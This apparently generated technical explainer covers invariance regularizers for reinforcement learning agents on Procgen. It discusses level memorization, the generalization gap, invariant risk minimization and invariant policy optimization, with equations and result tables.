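# Invariance Regularizers Across Procedurally Generated Training Levels in Deep Reinforcement Learning

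## How an agent can memorize its training levels

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers usually test it on video games. At each time step, the agent uses a neural network to choose a button to press based on the picture on the screen, and it occasionally scores points. Training adjusts the network to make choices that led to points more likely.

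Some games come with a level generator, a program that turns a random number into a new map with its own scenery and obstacles. Researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others, and agents tend to do much worse on the test levels. A large enough network can score well in training by recognizing each level and repeating what worked there, which doesn't help on new levels. A regularizer is an extra training term or constraint that steers a network away from solutions that fit only its training data. Invariance regularizers do this by pushing the agent's behavior, or the features behind it, to be the same across levels or groups of levels. Most of these methods date from 2020 and 2021.

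### Policy, value and advantage

A network that plays from pixels begins with an encoder, usually a stack of convolutional layers, which compresses the image into a feature vector of a few hundred numbers. Small output layers, called heads, take this vector as input. One head is the policy, or actor, which gives a probability for each action. Another is the value function, or critic, which predicts the discounted future reward if the agent keeps following its current policy. Discounting multiplies a reward *k* steps away by γ^*k*. With the common setting γ = 0.999, a reward 50 steps away keeps about 95% of its value.

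The policy chooses actions, and the critic predicts how many points the policy will earn on average from the current state. An action's advantage is how much better it is than that average. If the critic predicts 6 points and a particular jump leads to play worth 8, the jump has an advantage of 2 and training should make it more likely. Without the critic's prediction as a baseline, every action that happened to precede some reward would look like a success, including the poor ones.

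Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the standard algorithm of this actor-critic kind. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, built it as a loop. The agent plays for a fixed number of steps, the algorithm estimates an advantage for every action taken, and the network then makes several passes of gradient ascent over that batch before the agent collects a fresh one. Each round of updates approximately maximizes

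$$J(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)-c_1\big(V_\theta(s_t)-V_t^{\mathrm{targ}}\big)^2+c_2\,S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\Big]$$

Here ρ_t is the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, and Â_t is the estimated advantage. The first term raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Clipping removes any gain from moving the ratio further than ε (typically 0.2) from 1, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. The second term is the critic's squared prediction error. The third is an entropy bonus, which favors policies that spread probability across actions and so encourages exploration. The constants c₁ and c₂ weight the second and third terms.

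The second term appears in the same objective as the first because the two heads usually share one encoder. Schulman and colleagues used separate networks for their simulated robotics tasks, but *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) describes sharing as the standard practice for agents that learn from images. Sharing reduces computation. It also helps learning, because gradients from the policy term are sparse and noisy, while the value error gives the encoder a denser signal. However, anything useful for predicting value can then end up in the features that the policy uses.

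### Procgen

The usual benchmark is Procgen, a suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps to a coin at the far right. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze of 3×3 to 25×25 cells, and in Heist, the player needs colored keys to open the locks around a gem. The generator uses an integer seed to set the layout, the artwork and background, and where and when enemies appear, so the same seed always produces the same level. The games are also deterministic once a level has begun, so an agent can solve a level again by memorizing the sequence of button presses that solved it before.

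In all 16 games, the agent receives a color image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses one of 15 actions. Many of these actions are duplicates. In the eight games that Keshari (2026) examined in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, only 4 to 11 actions had distinct effects. The designers also kept the need for memory low, so most agents see a single frame at a time.

Procgen has a hard and an easy setting. To test generalization on the hard setting, Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 training levels, and they train for 200 million time steps. Most of the literature on invariance uses the easy setting, which takes roughly an eighth of the computing power. Agents train on 200 levels for 25 million steps and are then tested on the full distribution of levels. They get an average of 125,000 steps on each training level, which is plenty to memorize it.

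Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) formalize this setup in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They treat each game as one decision problem with an extra variable, the context, which is drawn at the start of an episode and stays fixed until it ends. In Procgen the context is the seed, drawn uniformly from 200 values in training and from all possible values in testing. The test levels come from the same generator with the same settings, so they are no harder or stranger than the training levels. When an agent fails on them, it is because 200 samples were few enough to allow a solution that works on those 200 levels but not in general.

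### The generalization gap

The standard measure of this failure is the generalization gap: average return on the training levels minus average return on unseen levels, where an episode's return is the total reward it collects. Raileanu and Fergus ran PPO ten times on each Procgen game under the easy protocol. In Maze, where finding the cheese pays 10 points, they found the following (means and standard deviations over the ten runs):

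| Method and game | Training levels | Unseen levels | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on Maze | 9.1 ± 0.2 | 5.5 ± 0.3 | 3.6 |

The agent solves about nine in ten of the mazes it practiced on and little more than half of the new ones. Even the result on new mazes overstates its ability, because a policy that cannot see the screen already scores about 5. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) measured a similar gap on Maze with their own agents, 38.8%, compared with 27.5% on the platform game Jumper and 13.1% on the digging game Miner. The gap is much smaller on CoinRun, where Raileanu and Fergus found that PPO scored 9.4 on training levels and 8.6 on unseen ones.

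An agent can have a small gap and still perform poorly. Kirk and colleagues point out that a random policy is likely to have a gap of zero, and they recommend judging methods first by their score on the test levels, with the gap as a supplement. Keshari says the gap is still the main number the field reports, and argues that it means little unless papers also report a random policy's return on the same levels.

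Training on more levels shrinks the generalization gap, but it takes a lot of them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) found substantial overfitting in agents trained on fewer than 4,000 CoinRun levels, and noticeable overfitting even at 16,000. Across Procgen, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Torrado and colleagues, 2018), policies trained on a single level of a Zelda-like game came close to the maximum score on that level but often did worse than random play on the others.

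Return on the training levels alone doesn't show whether an agent has memorized them. In one of the Procgen experiments, the agents always played the levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When the experimenters shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### Cues that identify a level

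To memorize a level, an agent needs a cue in its observations that shows which level it is in or how far it has progressed, and its network must learn the right actions to take in response to that cue.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found an agent doing this in the game Sonic the Hedgehog. The agent was rewarded for moving right and trained on 47 levels. Maps of which pixels influenced its choices highlighted the area around the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. Since the levels unfold the same way every time, the network could choose its next action from the clock reading alone. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the score on 11 unseen levels from 1,052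 to 1,141 with a small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with a larger one. Those gains are modest, though they are two to three times the standard deviation between runs. The clock was also not the only cue, as the maps highlighted clouds and background textures, which slide backward as Sonic runs forward.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line, where each level has its own parts and specifications. An overfitted agent may learn that three objects on the line mean it is in level 1, and that the triangle is the part to reject in level 1. Both are true in the training set, so the agent never has to compare the triangle with its specification.

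An agent can recognize a training level even without a visible cue. Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and the goal of Maze from an agent with memory. The agent can still work out which training maze it is in by bumping into walls and remembering where it has been. It solved 85% of its 128 training mazes but did about as well as a random policy on new ones.

Recognizing levels also helps the critic predict returns, because the same observation can have different values in different levels. Standard Procgen code nevertheless uses one value function for all levels, as Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) note in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*. In one of their toy problems, three actions give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in the first level and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the second, so the first action is best in both. A policy that picks evenly among the three averages 0.9 in the first level and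 0.2 in the second. A critic that cannot tell the levels apart predicts the mean, 0.55. Compared with that prediction, the worst action in the first level looks good (0.8) and the best action in the second looks bad (0.4). These errors cancel on average, and Liu and colleagues prove that learning in such toy problems still eventually reaches the best policy, though more erratically. When they gave the level's index to only the critic, the aggregate return on unseen Procgen levels rose by 21.2% or 40.8%, depending on the critic's design.

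Level identity is thus useful to the critic and dangerous to the policy. With a shared encoder, the two heads read the same features.

### Invariant risk minimization

The idea of using invariance to fix this comes from supervised learning, where a program learns to predict labels from examples. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts with a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the classifier learns the color of the ground and fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and the share of cows on pasture is 80% in one and 90% in the other. Comparing the two sets shows that the link between "green" and "cow" changes from one country to the other, while the link between the animal's shape and its name does not. Pooling the photographs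 hides this difference.

Arjovsky and colleagues call each such collection an environment. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which one and the same predictor is optimal in every training environment at once. With Φ for the encoder, w for the predictor on top of it and R^e for the prediction error in environment e, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^{e}(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^{e}(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

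The constraint means that no environment could lower its error by using its own predictor. Their small example illustrates this. Y equals a cause X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus a little more noise. X₁ and the noise in Y each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ is 1 in both environments. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₂ is about 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second, so X₂ violates the constraint. Ordinary training on the pooled data would still rely heavily on X₂, because X₂ tracks Y more closely than X₁ does, and the resulting predictions would be badly wrong once something other than Y began to drive X₂.

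Solving the constrained problem directly would require an inner optimization for every environment, so the practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty. It fixes w at 1 and adds the squared gradient of the error with respect to w for each environment. If this gradient is zero in every environment, slightly rescaling the output would not reduce the error in any of them.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can be applied to games by treating each level as an environment and replacing the classifier with a policy. The seed identifies the level each image came from. Features on which one policy is optimal in all the training levels should describe walls, enemies and goals, since the meaning of the background color changes from level to level. However, an encoder that discards everything is perfectly invariant but useless. IRM also compares environments only where their features overlap,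 so if the features identify the level, there is no overlap, and a policy that memorizes the levels can fully satisfy the constraint.

Three families of methods try to learn features that carry over to new levels, though they differ on whether they treat a single level, a domain (a group of levels that share some factor, such as background color) or an arbitrary subset of levels as an environment. Invariant policy optimization applies IRM almost unchanged, searching for features on which one policy is optimal in every training environment. Adversarial methods train a second network to predict from the features which level or domain an image came from, and train the encoder to make those predictions fail. Decoupling uses separate networks for the policy and the value function, so that what the value function learns about particular levels stays out of the policy's features.

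## What counts as an environment

An invariance penalty compares environments, so it can only remove what differs between them. For example, a game might have red keys in some levels and green keys in others. If the red levels form one environment and the green levels another, the penalty removes key color from the policy but keeps what the policy needs to find a key. If each level is its own environment, walls and goals also differ between environments, so the penalty applies to them too.

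Published methods define an environment in very different ways. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) groups levels by a factor such as key color. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (DARL; Li, François-Lavet et al., 2021) labels simulated robot tasks by their background image. WAPPO, introduced in *Visual Transfer for Reinforcement Learning via Wasserstein Domain Confusion* (Roy and Konidaris, 2020), compares two visual styles. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp et al., 2020) trains an ensemble of policies on separate subsets of levels. *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz et al., 2020) masks gradients that disagree between single levels. IDAAC (Raileanu and Fergus) has no environment label and compares pairs of time steps from one episode.

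In all of these experiments the rule for earning reward stays the same. What else may differ depends on the method:

| Method | Unit of sameness | Who supplies the label | Number in training | What differs between units | Can one policy be optimal in all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant policy optimization | A domain of many levels, such as one key color | Experimenters, who set the factor | 2 in the key and door tasks, 2 to 10 in a control problem | Observations or dynamics | Yes, by assumption |
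| DARL | A background image | Experimenters, who choose the images | 4 | Observations | Yes |
| WAPPO | A visual style | Experimenters, who modify the games | 2 (one source, one target) | Observations | Yes |
| Policy ensembles | A subset of levels | The seeds, plus an arbitrary split | 10 subsets of 500 levels | Layout and looks, by chance | Not guaranteed |
| Gradient masks | A single level | The seed | 64 | Layout and looks | Yes, because all levels share one expert to imitate |
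| IDAAC | A pair of time steps from one episode | Nobody; the order of the steps is enough | No fixed set | Progress through the level | The penalty does not require it |

### Contextual and block decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a game. It consists of states, actions, a reward rule and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Often the agent sees only an observation of the state, such as the picture on the screen.

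A contextual Markov decision process adds the context *c*, which stays fixed for a whole episode. In the version that Garcin and colleagues use, each context corresponds to exactly one level, and everything except the set of actions may depend on it:

$$s_0\sim P_0(\cdot\mid c),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim T(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t,c),\qquad r_t=R(s_t,a_t,c),\qquad o_t=\Omega(s_t,c)$$

These are the starting state, the next state, the reward and the observation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the context as a hidden part of the state, so an agent can benefit from working out which context it is in.

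A block Markov decision process is much more restrictive. It has hidden states and an emission function *q*, which turns a hidden state into an image. Within a family of such processes, only the images and the emission function change from one environment *e* to the next:

$$x_t\sim q_e(\cdot\mid s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad r_t=R(s_t,a_t)$$

A single image must also contain everything that matters for what happens next. Under these conditions, one policy can be optimal in every environment, because the best action depends only on the hidden state and each image reveals that state. In Roy and Konidaris's example, a cart has to balance a pole, and the right push depends on the position of the cart and pole, not on their colors.

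### Domains that experimenters set

Sonar and colleagues define a domain as a decision process with its own dynamics, observations and reward rule, together with a distribution over levels. They use "environment" only for a single level, so their domains correspond to the environments in IRM.

In one task, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. It trains on 48 levels, half with red keys and half with green, and is tested on levels with grey keys. The positions of the key, door, goal and obstacles vary within each color. Labeling environments by key color therefore separates color, which should not matter to the agent's behavior, from layout, which should.

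The objective is the best worst case over all domains, including domains that are absent from training:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{d\in D_{\text{all}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{e\sim\mathcal{D}^{d}}\big[R_e(\pi)\big]$$

Here R_e(π) is the return of policy π in level *e*, and 𝒟^d is the distribution of levels in domain *d*. Success with red and green keys doesn't guarantee success with grey ones unless some assumption connects them. Sonar and colleagues assume that the domains are different interventions on one causal process, and that these interventions leave the optimal actions unchanged. An intervention replaces one or more of the rules that generate the data and keeps the others, such as changing only the color of the keys.

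Repainting keys clearly meets this condition, but their door-opening task meets it less clearly. A simulated robot opens doors whose hinges have a friction of 0 in one domain and 0.1 in the other, so the dynamics differ, and the agent does not observe the friction. A stiffer hinge presumably needs a little more force, so the best action is unlikely to be exactly the same in both domains, although a firm hold on the handle may be close to optimal in either.

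Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty by changing only the background image. They use four still images in training and two new ones in testing, and the label identifies the image. The physics are identical, so the block model fits by construction.

WAPPO also relies on the block model, but ordinary Procgen levels violate it because they differ in states and dynamics as well as appearance. Roy and Konidaris modified all 16 games so that only the appearance changes. In each trial, the agent plays for reward in the source style and also receives images from the target style, without rewards and not paired with source images. The agent therefore sees the test style during training, which the standard Procgen protocol does not allow. A good score in this setting shows that an agent can adapt to a visual style it has already seen, but is little evidence that it can handle new layouts.

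### Levels as environments

The seed is the only ready-made environment label in unmodified games. Bertran and colleagues treat each training level as an "instance", a fixed function from any sequence of actions to the resulting states, images and rewards. They split 500 CoinRun levels into ten subsets and assume that each subset is large enough to represent the whole game. Subsets of about fifty independently generated levels differ only by chance. IRM needs nearly the reverse, because it learns from systematic differences between environments, such as the two countries with different shares of cows on pasture.

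A policy that generalizes well may also be suboptimal on the training levels. A CoinRun agent sees only part of the level at a time, so on a new level it should jump cautiously in case there is an enemy where it lands. On a level it has memorized, it can take a running jump wherever the landing spot is clear. Bertran and colleagues prove that a policy based only on what the observations reveal about the current state can do worse on the training levels than one that also infers which level it is in.

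Their toy example has a single state and several actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Suppose there are ten actions, and one gives a reward of 1 60% of the time while the others do so 30% of the time. The best general policy always picks the 60% action and averages 0.6 per step. If a seed fixes the random outcomes in advance, at least one action gives a reward of 1 on 98% of the steps, so an agent that has memorized the outcomes averages 0.98. The same memorized choices average only about 0.36 when the game draws new outcomes.

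Their CoinRun experiments show a milder version of this. An agent trained on 500 levels with almost no regularization scored 9.74 on those levels, while an agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels scored 9.14 on them. On unseen levels, the first agent scored 7.47 and the second scored 9.05.

Any method that applies the IRM constraint to single levels can run into a problem, even if the shared features leave out the background. A policy fitted to one level could exploit the fact that the level's landing spots are clear, and so beat the general policy there. The general policy would then violate the constraint.

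Parascandolo and colleagues avoid the problem by using imitation instead of reward. They trained an expert on the full range of CoinRun levels, recorded 1,000 states from each of 64 levels along with the expert's action probabilities, and trained a second network to copy those probabilities. Because the expert is one policy that plays every level, they know that a single solution can fit all 64 environments. When an agent learns from reward on 64 levels, no such solution is guaranteed to exist.

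Raileanu and Fergus also define each seed as a separate decision process, with its own states, dynamics, observations and rewards, but their penalty never uses the seed. It takes two time steps from one episode and trains the encoder to produce features that don't reveal which came first. They do this because levels differ in length, so features that show how many steps remain can help to identify the level. In their example from the game Ninja, a PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and another in 50. They expect the penalty to help most when the agent sees only part of the level, has a goal to reach and faces levels of varying length.

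### Seeds and interventions

Changing a Procgen seed from 17 to 18 redraws the walls, enemies, artwork and background together, whereas repainting a key changes one factor. It is impossible to tell from the seed numbers what changed or by how much. *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) points out that the seed is only an identifier, and shows that levels within the easy setting can differ greatly in difficulty and that some are harder than levels from the hard setting.

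Tan and colleagues rewrote the games to let researchers control more than 200 settings, including the number of sections in a level and the size of the visible region. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends this kind of benchmark, which combines random generation with factors that experimenters can control. Not every setting would make a suitable domain for an invariance method, because many of those that Tan and colleagues describe, such as the player's speed or the reward for finishing, alter the task itself and so may change which actions are best.

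Seeds also pose a different statistical problem from interventions. Procgen tests agents on new draws from the same generator, so the aim is a good average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim P(c)}\big[R_c(\pi)\big]$$

Bertran and colleagues prove that, for any policy chosen in advance, its average return on a random set of levels is an unbiased estimate of its return on the whole game. Overfitting arises because training selects a policy to suit the sample. A larger sample reduces this overfitting but does not help with a new key color, such as grey when the training levels contain only red and green keys.

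Levels also differ in layout, and a policy has to respond to layout, which limits how similar its features can be across levels. Garcin and colleagues prove that features must carry some information about the level if the observations do and some feature value is more or less common in one level than it is overall.

In their assembly-line example, the ideal policy features have only two values, "accept" and "reject". Suppose half of the parts in one level are defective, compared with a fifth overall. The "reject" value then helps identify the level, even though it encodes only the correct action. An adversarial method that made the features equally common in every level would have to damage them. DARL avoids this conflict because a robot that behaves the same way passes through the same states whatever the background. IRM is also less strict, since it allows a feature value to be more common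 in some environments as long as the best response to it is the same.

### How much data each level supplies

A penalty needs enough data from each environment to measure how the policy behaves there. In the standard Procgen settings that Raileanu and Fergus used, PPO plays 64 games in parallel for 256 steps before each round of updates:

$$64\times256=16{,}384\ \text{steps},\qquad \frac{16{,}384}{200\ \text{levels}}\approx 82\ \text{steps per level}$$

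PPO divides the batch into eight minibatches, so each gradient step uses only about ten frames per level. If the same batch came from two domains, each domain would supply 8,192 frames per round.

The 82 steps are an average. The actual shares are uneven because settings with longer episodes contribute more samples, as Tan and colleagues note, and because each of the 64 games moves to a randomly chosen level when an episode ends. Episodes in the CoinRun experiments of Bertran and colleagues lasted 45 to 50 steps on average, so a batch would include about 400 visits to levels, counting episodes that the batch cuts off at either end. Spread at random over 200 levels, these would average two visits per level, and about 27 levels would get none. If episodes last longer than 256 steps, each of the 64 games reaches at most two levels per batch, so at least 72 of the 200 levels would be missing.

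Small samples are especially harmful when a penalty squares an estimate, as the practical version of IRM does with the gradient for each environment. Let g_e be the true gradient in environment *e*, ĝ_e its estimate from *n* independent steps, and σ² the variance of the noise in a single step. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat g_e\rVert^2=\lVert g_e\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With 82 steps instead of 8,192, the noise term is 100 times as large and may obscure the quantity of interest. In practice the noise is even larger, because consecutive frames of a game resemble each other and so carry less information than independent ones. Grouping the levels into ten subsets of 20 would reduce the noise by supplying about 1,640 steps per subset. Parascandolo and colleagues did not have this shortage, because their imitation data contained the same 1,000 states for every level throughout training.

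### Cues that are the same everywhere

Parascandolo and colleagues compare environments to second-hand books of chess puzzles. Someone has marked the solutions with red arrows in one book and written them out by hand in the other. A reader could solve every puzzle in both books without learning chess, but comparing the books reveals the two shortcuts, because each works in only one of them. If both books had red arrows, comparing them would not reveal that shortcut.

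Penalties that compare environments do not remove a cue that calls for the same action in every environment. Such a cue satisfies the IRM constraint. It does not help a domain classifier tell the environments apart, so adversarial training does not push the encoder to discard it. Its gradients have the same sign in every level, so they pass through the mask. IDAAC compares moments within an episode, so it misses different cues. For example, it does not penalize a background color that stays constant throughout a level, because the color does not by itself show which of two frames came first, even if it identifies the level.

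In Ninja, the goal is always to the right of the agent. A policy that had only learned to head right would not incur any of these penalties for doing so. It would also do reasonably well on Procgen's test levels, where the goal is still on the right, but it would fail if someone moved the goal to the left.

The colored-key task contains a less obvious example. The agent receives colors as integers, with red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5. Sonar and colleagues chose grey for testing because its number is furthest from those of the training colors, red and green. Both training numbers are low, so a network could depend on the number being low without violating the constraint, and then fail on grey. A third training color with a higher number would let the penalty detect that dependence.

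## Invariant policy optimization

Sonar and colleagues carry the IRM constraint over from classifiers to policies with few changes. In invariant policy optimization (IPO), an action predictor π chooses actions from the features that an encoder Φ provides, and the two together form the policy. With R^d for the average return in domain *d* and *n* for the number of training domains, the problem is

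$$\max_{\Phi,\,\pi}\ \sum_{d=1}^{n}R^{d}(\pi\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\bar\pi}R^{d}(\bar\pi\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } d$$

As in IRM, the constraint rules out any predictor that a specialist could beat in some domain using the same features. A predictor that handles red keys well but does worse with green ones violates the constraint, even if its total return is high. Sonar and colleagues hope that the features that satisfy the constraint will capture the "causes of successful actions", such as the key's location, and leave out its color.

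The inner optimization for each domain takes even more computation here than in IRM, because it is itself a reinforcement learning problem.

### A game with one policy per domain

To avoid this, Sonar and colleagues borrow a reformulation that Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, devised for classifiers. Each domain becomes a player with its own predictor π^d. The agent always acts on the average of all the predictors, whichever domain it is in, and each player adjusts its own predictor to raise the return of that average in its own domain:

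$$\pi^{d}\in\arg\max_{\bar\pi^{d}}\ R^{d}\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\Big[\bar\pi^{d}+\sum_{i\neq d}\pi^{i}\Big]\circ\Phi\Big)\quad\text{for every } d$$

When no player can gain by changing only its own predictor, the game is at a Nash equilibrium. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averages found at equilibria are exactly the predictors that satisfy the IRM constraint. The proof is short. Suppose the average is not the best predictor for domain *d*, and π′ would do better there. Player *d* can then switch to

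$$\tilde\pi^{d}=n\,\pi'-\sum_{i\neq d}\pi^{i}$$

which cancels the other players' contributions and makes the average equal π′. The player gains, so the starting point was not an equilibrium. In the other direction, if the average is already the best predictor in every domain, a player who deviates only produces some other predictor, and that cannot earn more.

This proof does not depend on whether the players optimize classification error or game score, so it also applies to policies. It requires that the sum of any two allowed predictors, and any constant multiple of one, also be an allowed predictor. Linear functions meet this requirement, but neural networks of a fixed size meet it only approximately, because representing the sum of two networks generally requires a larger network.

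The same requirement affects how to average policies. If the players in a two-domain game averaged their action probabilities, neither could push an action's probability below half of what the other gave it. Sonar and colleagues instead average the scores that each network assigns to the actions and convert the averages into probabilities with a softmax, so either player can override the other by using larger scores. For example, if one player scores "pick up" 2 points above "turn" and the other scores it 4 points below, the averaged difference is −1, and the agent picks up with a probability of 27% when these are the only two actions.

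For continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's gripper, each player outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the algorithm averages both. A player can cancel the others' means but not their standard deviations, because its own standard deviation can't be negative.

### The training loop

The algorithm alternates between the encoder and the players:

1. Set the encoder. In the fixed version, Φ is the identity, so the predictors read the raw observation. In the variable version, a round of PPO updates Φ to raise the summed return over all domains.
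2. Take the first domain and run a round of PPO on the return of the average policy there, changing only that domain's predictor.
3. Recompute the average, so that the next player responds to the latest version.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other domains.
5. Make *K* such passes through the domains, then go back to step 1. Stop after a set number of iterations.

In the actor-critic version, each domain has its own actor and critic, and step 2 updates both. Game theorists call this kind of turn-taking best response dynamics, although one round of PPO moves a player only part of the way to its best response.

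The loop is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Ahuja and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures of clothing, which they had colored so that color predicted the label better than shape did, and their loop oscillated. Accuracy on the training data swung between about 88%, when the averaged classifier relied on color, and 75%, when it mostly ignored color. One player learned from the pictures in which color was misleading and weakened the classifier's dependence on it. The other player's environment had more pictures in which color predicted the label correctly, so that player restored the dependence on its turn.

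They dealt with this by stopping training, after a minimum number of steps, as soon as the training accuracy fell below a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy plot. On test pictures where color was misleading, the fixed and variable versions scored 69.3% and 70.2%, compared with 55.3% for IRM with the gradient penalty and 22.5% for ordinary training. These results depend partly on the stopping rule, and the IPO algorithm has no equivalent rule.

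### An encoder that does nothing

Sonar and colleagues found little benefit in updating the encoder, and they fixed it to the identity in both of their neural network experiments. They reason that if an encoder can remove color and a predictor can act on what remains, the predictor network can do both. Ahuja and colleagues also prove that an identity encoder is enough to recover every invariant predictor that smooth, invertible encoders could provide.

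An encoder that discards color is not invertible, however, so the theorem leaves out the most important case. The informal argument shows that a policy reading the raw observation can ignore color, but not that the constraint would make it do so. When the encoder is the identity, the constraint compares each policy with others that can use color. In the example of cows and camels, the pasture is informative in both countries, so a classifier that used only the animal's shape would do worse than one that also used the ground, and would fail the condition.

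*Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, studies two environments with linear predictors and an identity encoder. If the best-fitting coefficients differ between the environments and the players may use weights of any size, the game has no equilibrium in which each player settles on definite weights. In a test with one causal feature and one spurious feature, whose ideal coefficients were 1 and 0, the unrestricted game ended at 0.34 and 0.67, the same as ordinary regression on the pooled data. This result would be expected from small gradient steps, because each player moves its weights along the gradient of its own error, so the combined weights move along the sum of the gradients, as they do in pooled training.

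Limiting every weight to between −2 and 2 brought the result to 0.95 and 0.05. The players pushed the spurious coefficient in opposite directions until their weights reached the limits, where their contributions nearly canceled. The published version of IPO does not limit the weights this way.

### Linear control with distractors

The first of the three IPO experiments is a control problem without images or neural networks. The state *s* is a list of 20 numbers, which the agent has to steer toward zero without using large actions. It sees the state twice, through two matrices:

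$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t,\qquad o_t=\begin{bmatrix}W s_t\\ V_d s_t\end{bmatrix},\qquad a_t=Ko_t,\qquad \text{cost}=\sum_t \big(s_t^{\top}s_t+a_t^{\top}a_t\big)$$

The matrix W is the same in every domain. V_d, which mixes the same 20 numbers into 1,000 distractors, differs between domains. Within a single domain, the distractors are as informative as the clean signal, but a policy that relies on them fails when V_d changes.

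Sonar and colleagues compared IPO with gradient descent on the pooled cost and with an overparameterized version, which writes K as a product of two larger matrices. Song and colleagues had found that this overparameterization favors policies that depend less on distractors. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the cost in a new domain over ten seeds, so lower is better. The oracle sees the true state.

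| Method | 2 training domains | 5 training domains | 10 training domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 97.7 ± 5.4 | 78.6 ± 5.4 | 68.8 ± 3.9 |
| Overparameterization | 86.2 ± 3.0 | 64.5 ± 1.9 | 51.4 ± 1.0 |
| IPO, fixed encoder | 78.8 ± 3.5 | 52.3 ± 1.8 | 43.2 ± 1.1 |
| IPO, variable encoder | 71.3 ± 2.1 | 53.9 ± 1.1 | 45.3 ± 0.5 |
| Oracle | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

Both versions of IPO beat both baselines by more than the spread across seeds. With ten domains, the fixed version removed about 70% of gradient descent's excess cost over the oracle, while overparameterization removed about 47%. The advantage depends on having many distractors. With five domains and only 100 distractors, overparameterization did best, with a cost of 36.3 ± 0.5 compared with 38.5 ± 0.6 for the better version of IPO.

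The gains are real, but the invariance constraint probably doesn't explain them. Split K into a part K₁ that reads the clean signal and a part K₂ that reads the distractors, and let K* be the best response to the true state. K* is the same in all domains, because they share their dynamics and costs. A policy is therefore optimal in every training domain if

$$K_1W+K_2V_d=K^{*}\quad\text{for every training domain } d$$

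Each row of K₂ has 1,000 free entries and must satisfy 20 equations per domain. With up to 50 domains, these equations generally have a solution even when K₁ is zero, so a policy that reads only distractors can satisfy the constraint perfectly. This holds for every combination of domains and distractors that Sonar and colleagues tried. IPO must therefore avoid such policies because of how training proceeds. One candidate explanation is the optimizer, Adam, which scales its steps separately for each parameter, so dividing K among several players changes the updates. Another is the learning rate, which was half as large for IPO as for the baselines.

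### Colored keys and doors

In the colored-key task, the agent earns 1 − 0.9*t*/250 for reaching the goal after *t* steps and nothing if it runs out of time. PPO and IPO both averaged 0.94 with the training colors, which corresponds to about 17 steps.

In the door task, the robot observes the position and velocity of its hook and the position of the handle. The 32 training levels use hinge frictions of 0 and 0.1, with three quarters of the levels at one setting and a quarter at the other. The tests use frictions of 1.1 to 1.5.

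| Test | PPO | IPO | Difference | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey keys, average reward | 0.80 ± 0.12 | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Doors opened, friction 1.1 | 96.6% ± 2.1 | 99.0% ± 1.3 | 2.4 points | 5 |
| Doors opened, friction 1.3 | 89.8% ± 8.1 | 93.8% ± 5.9 | 4.0 points | 5 |
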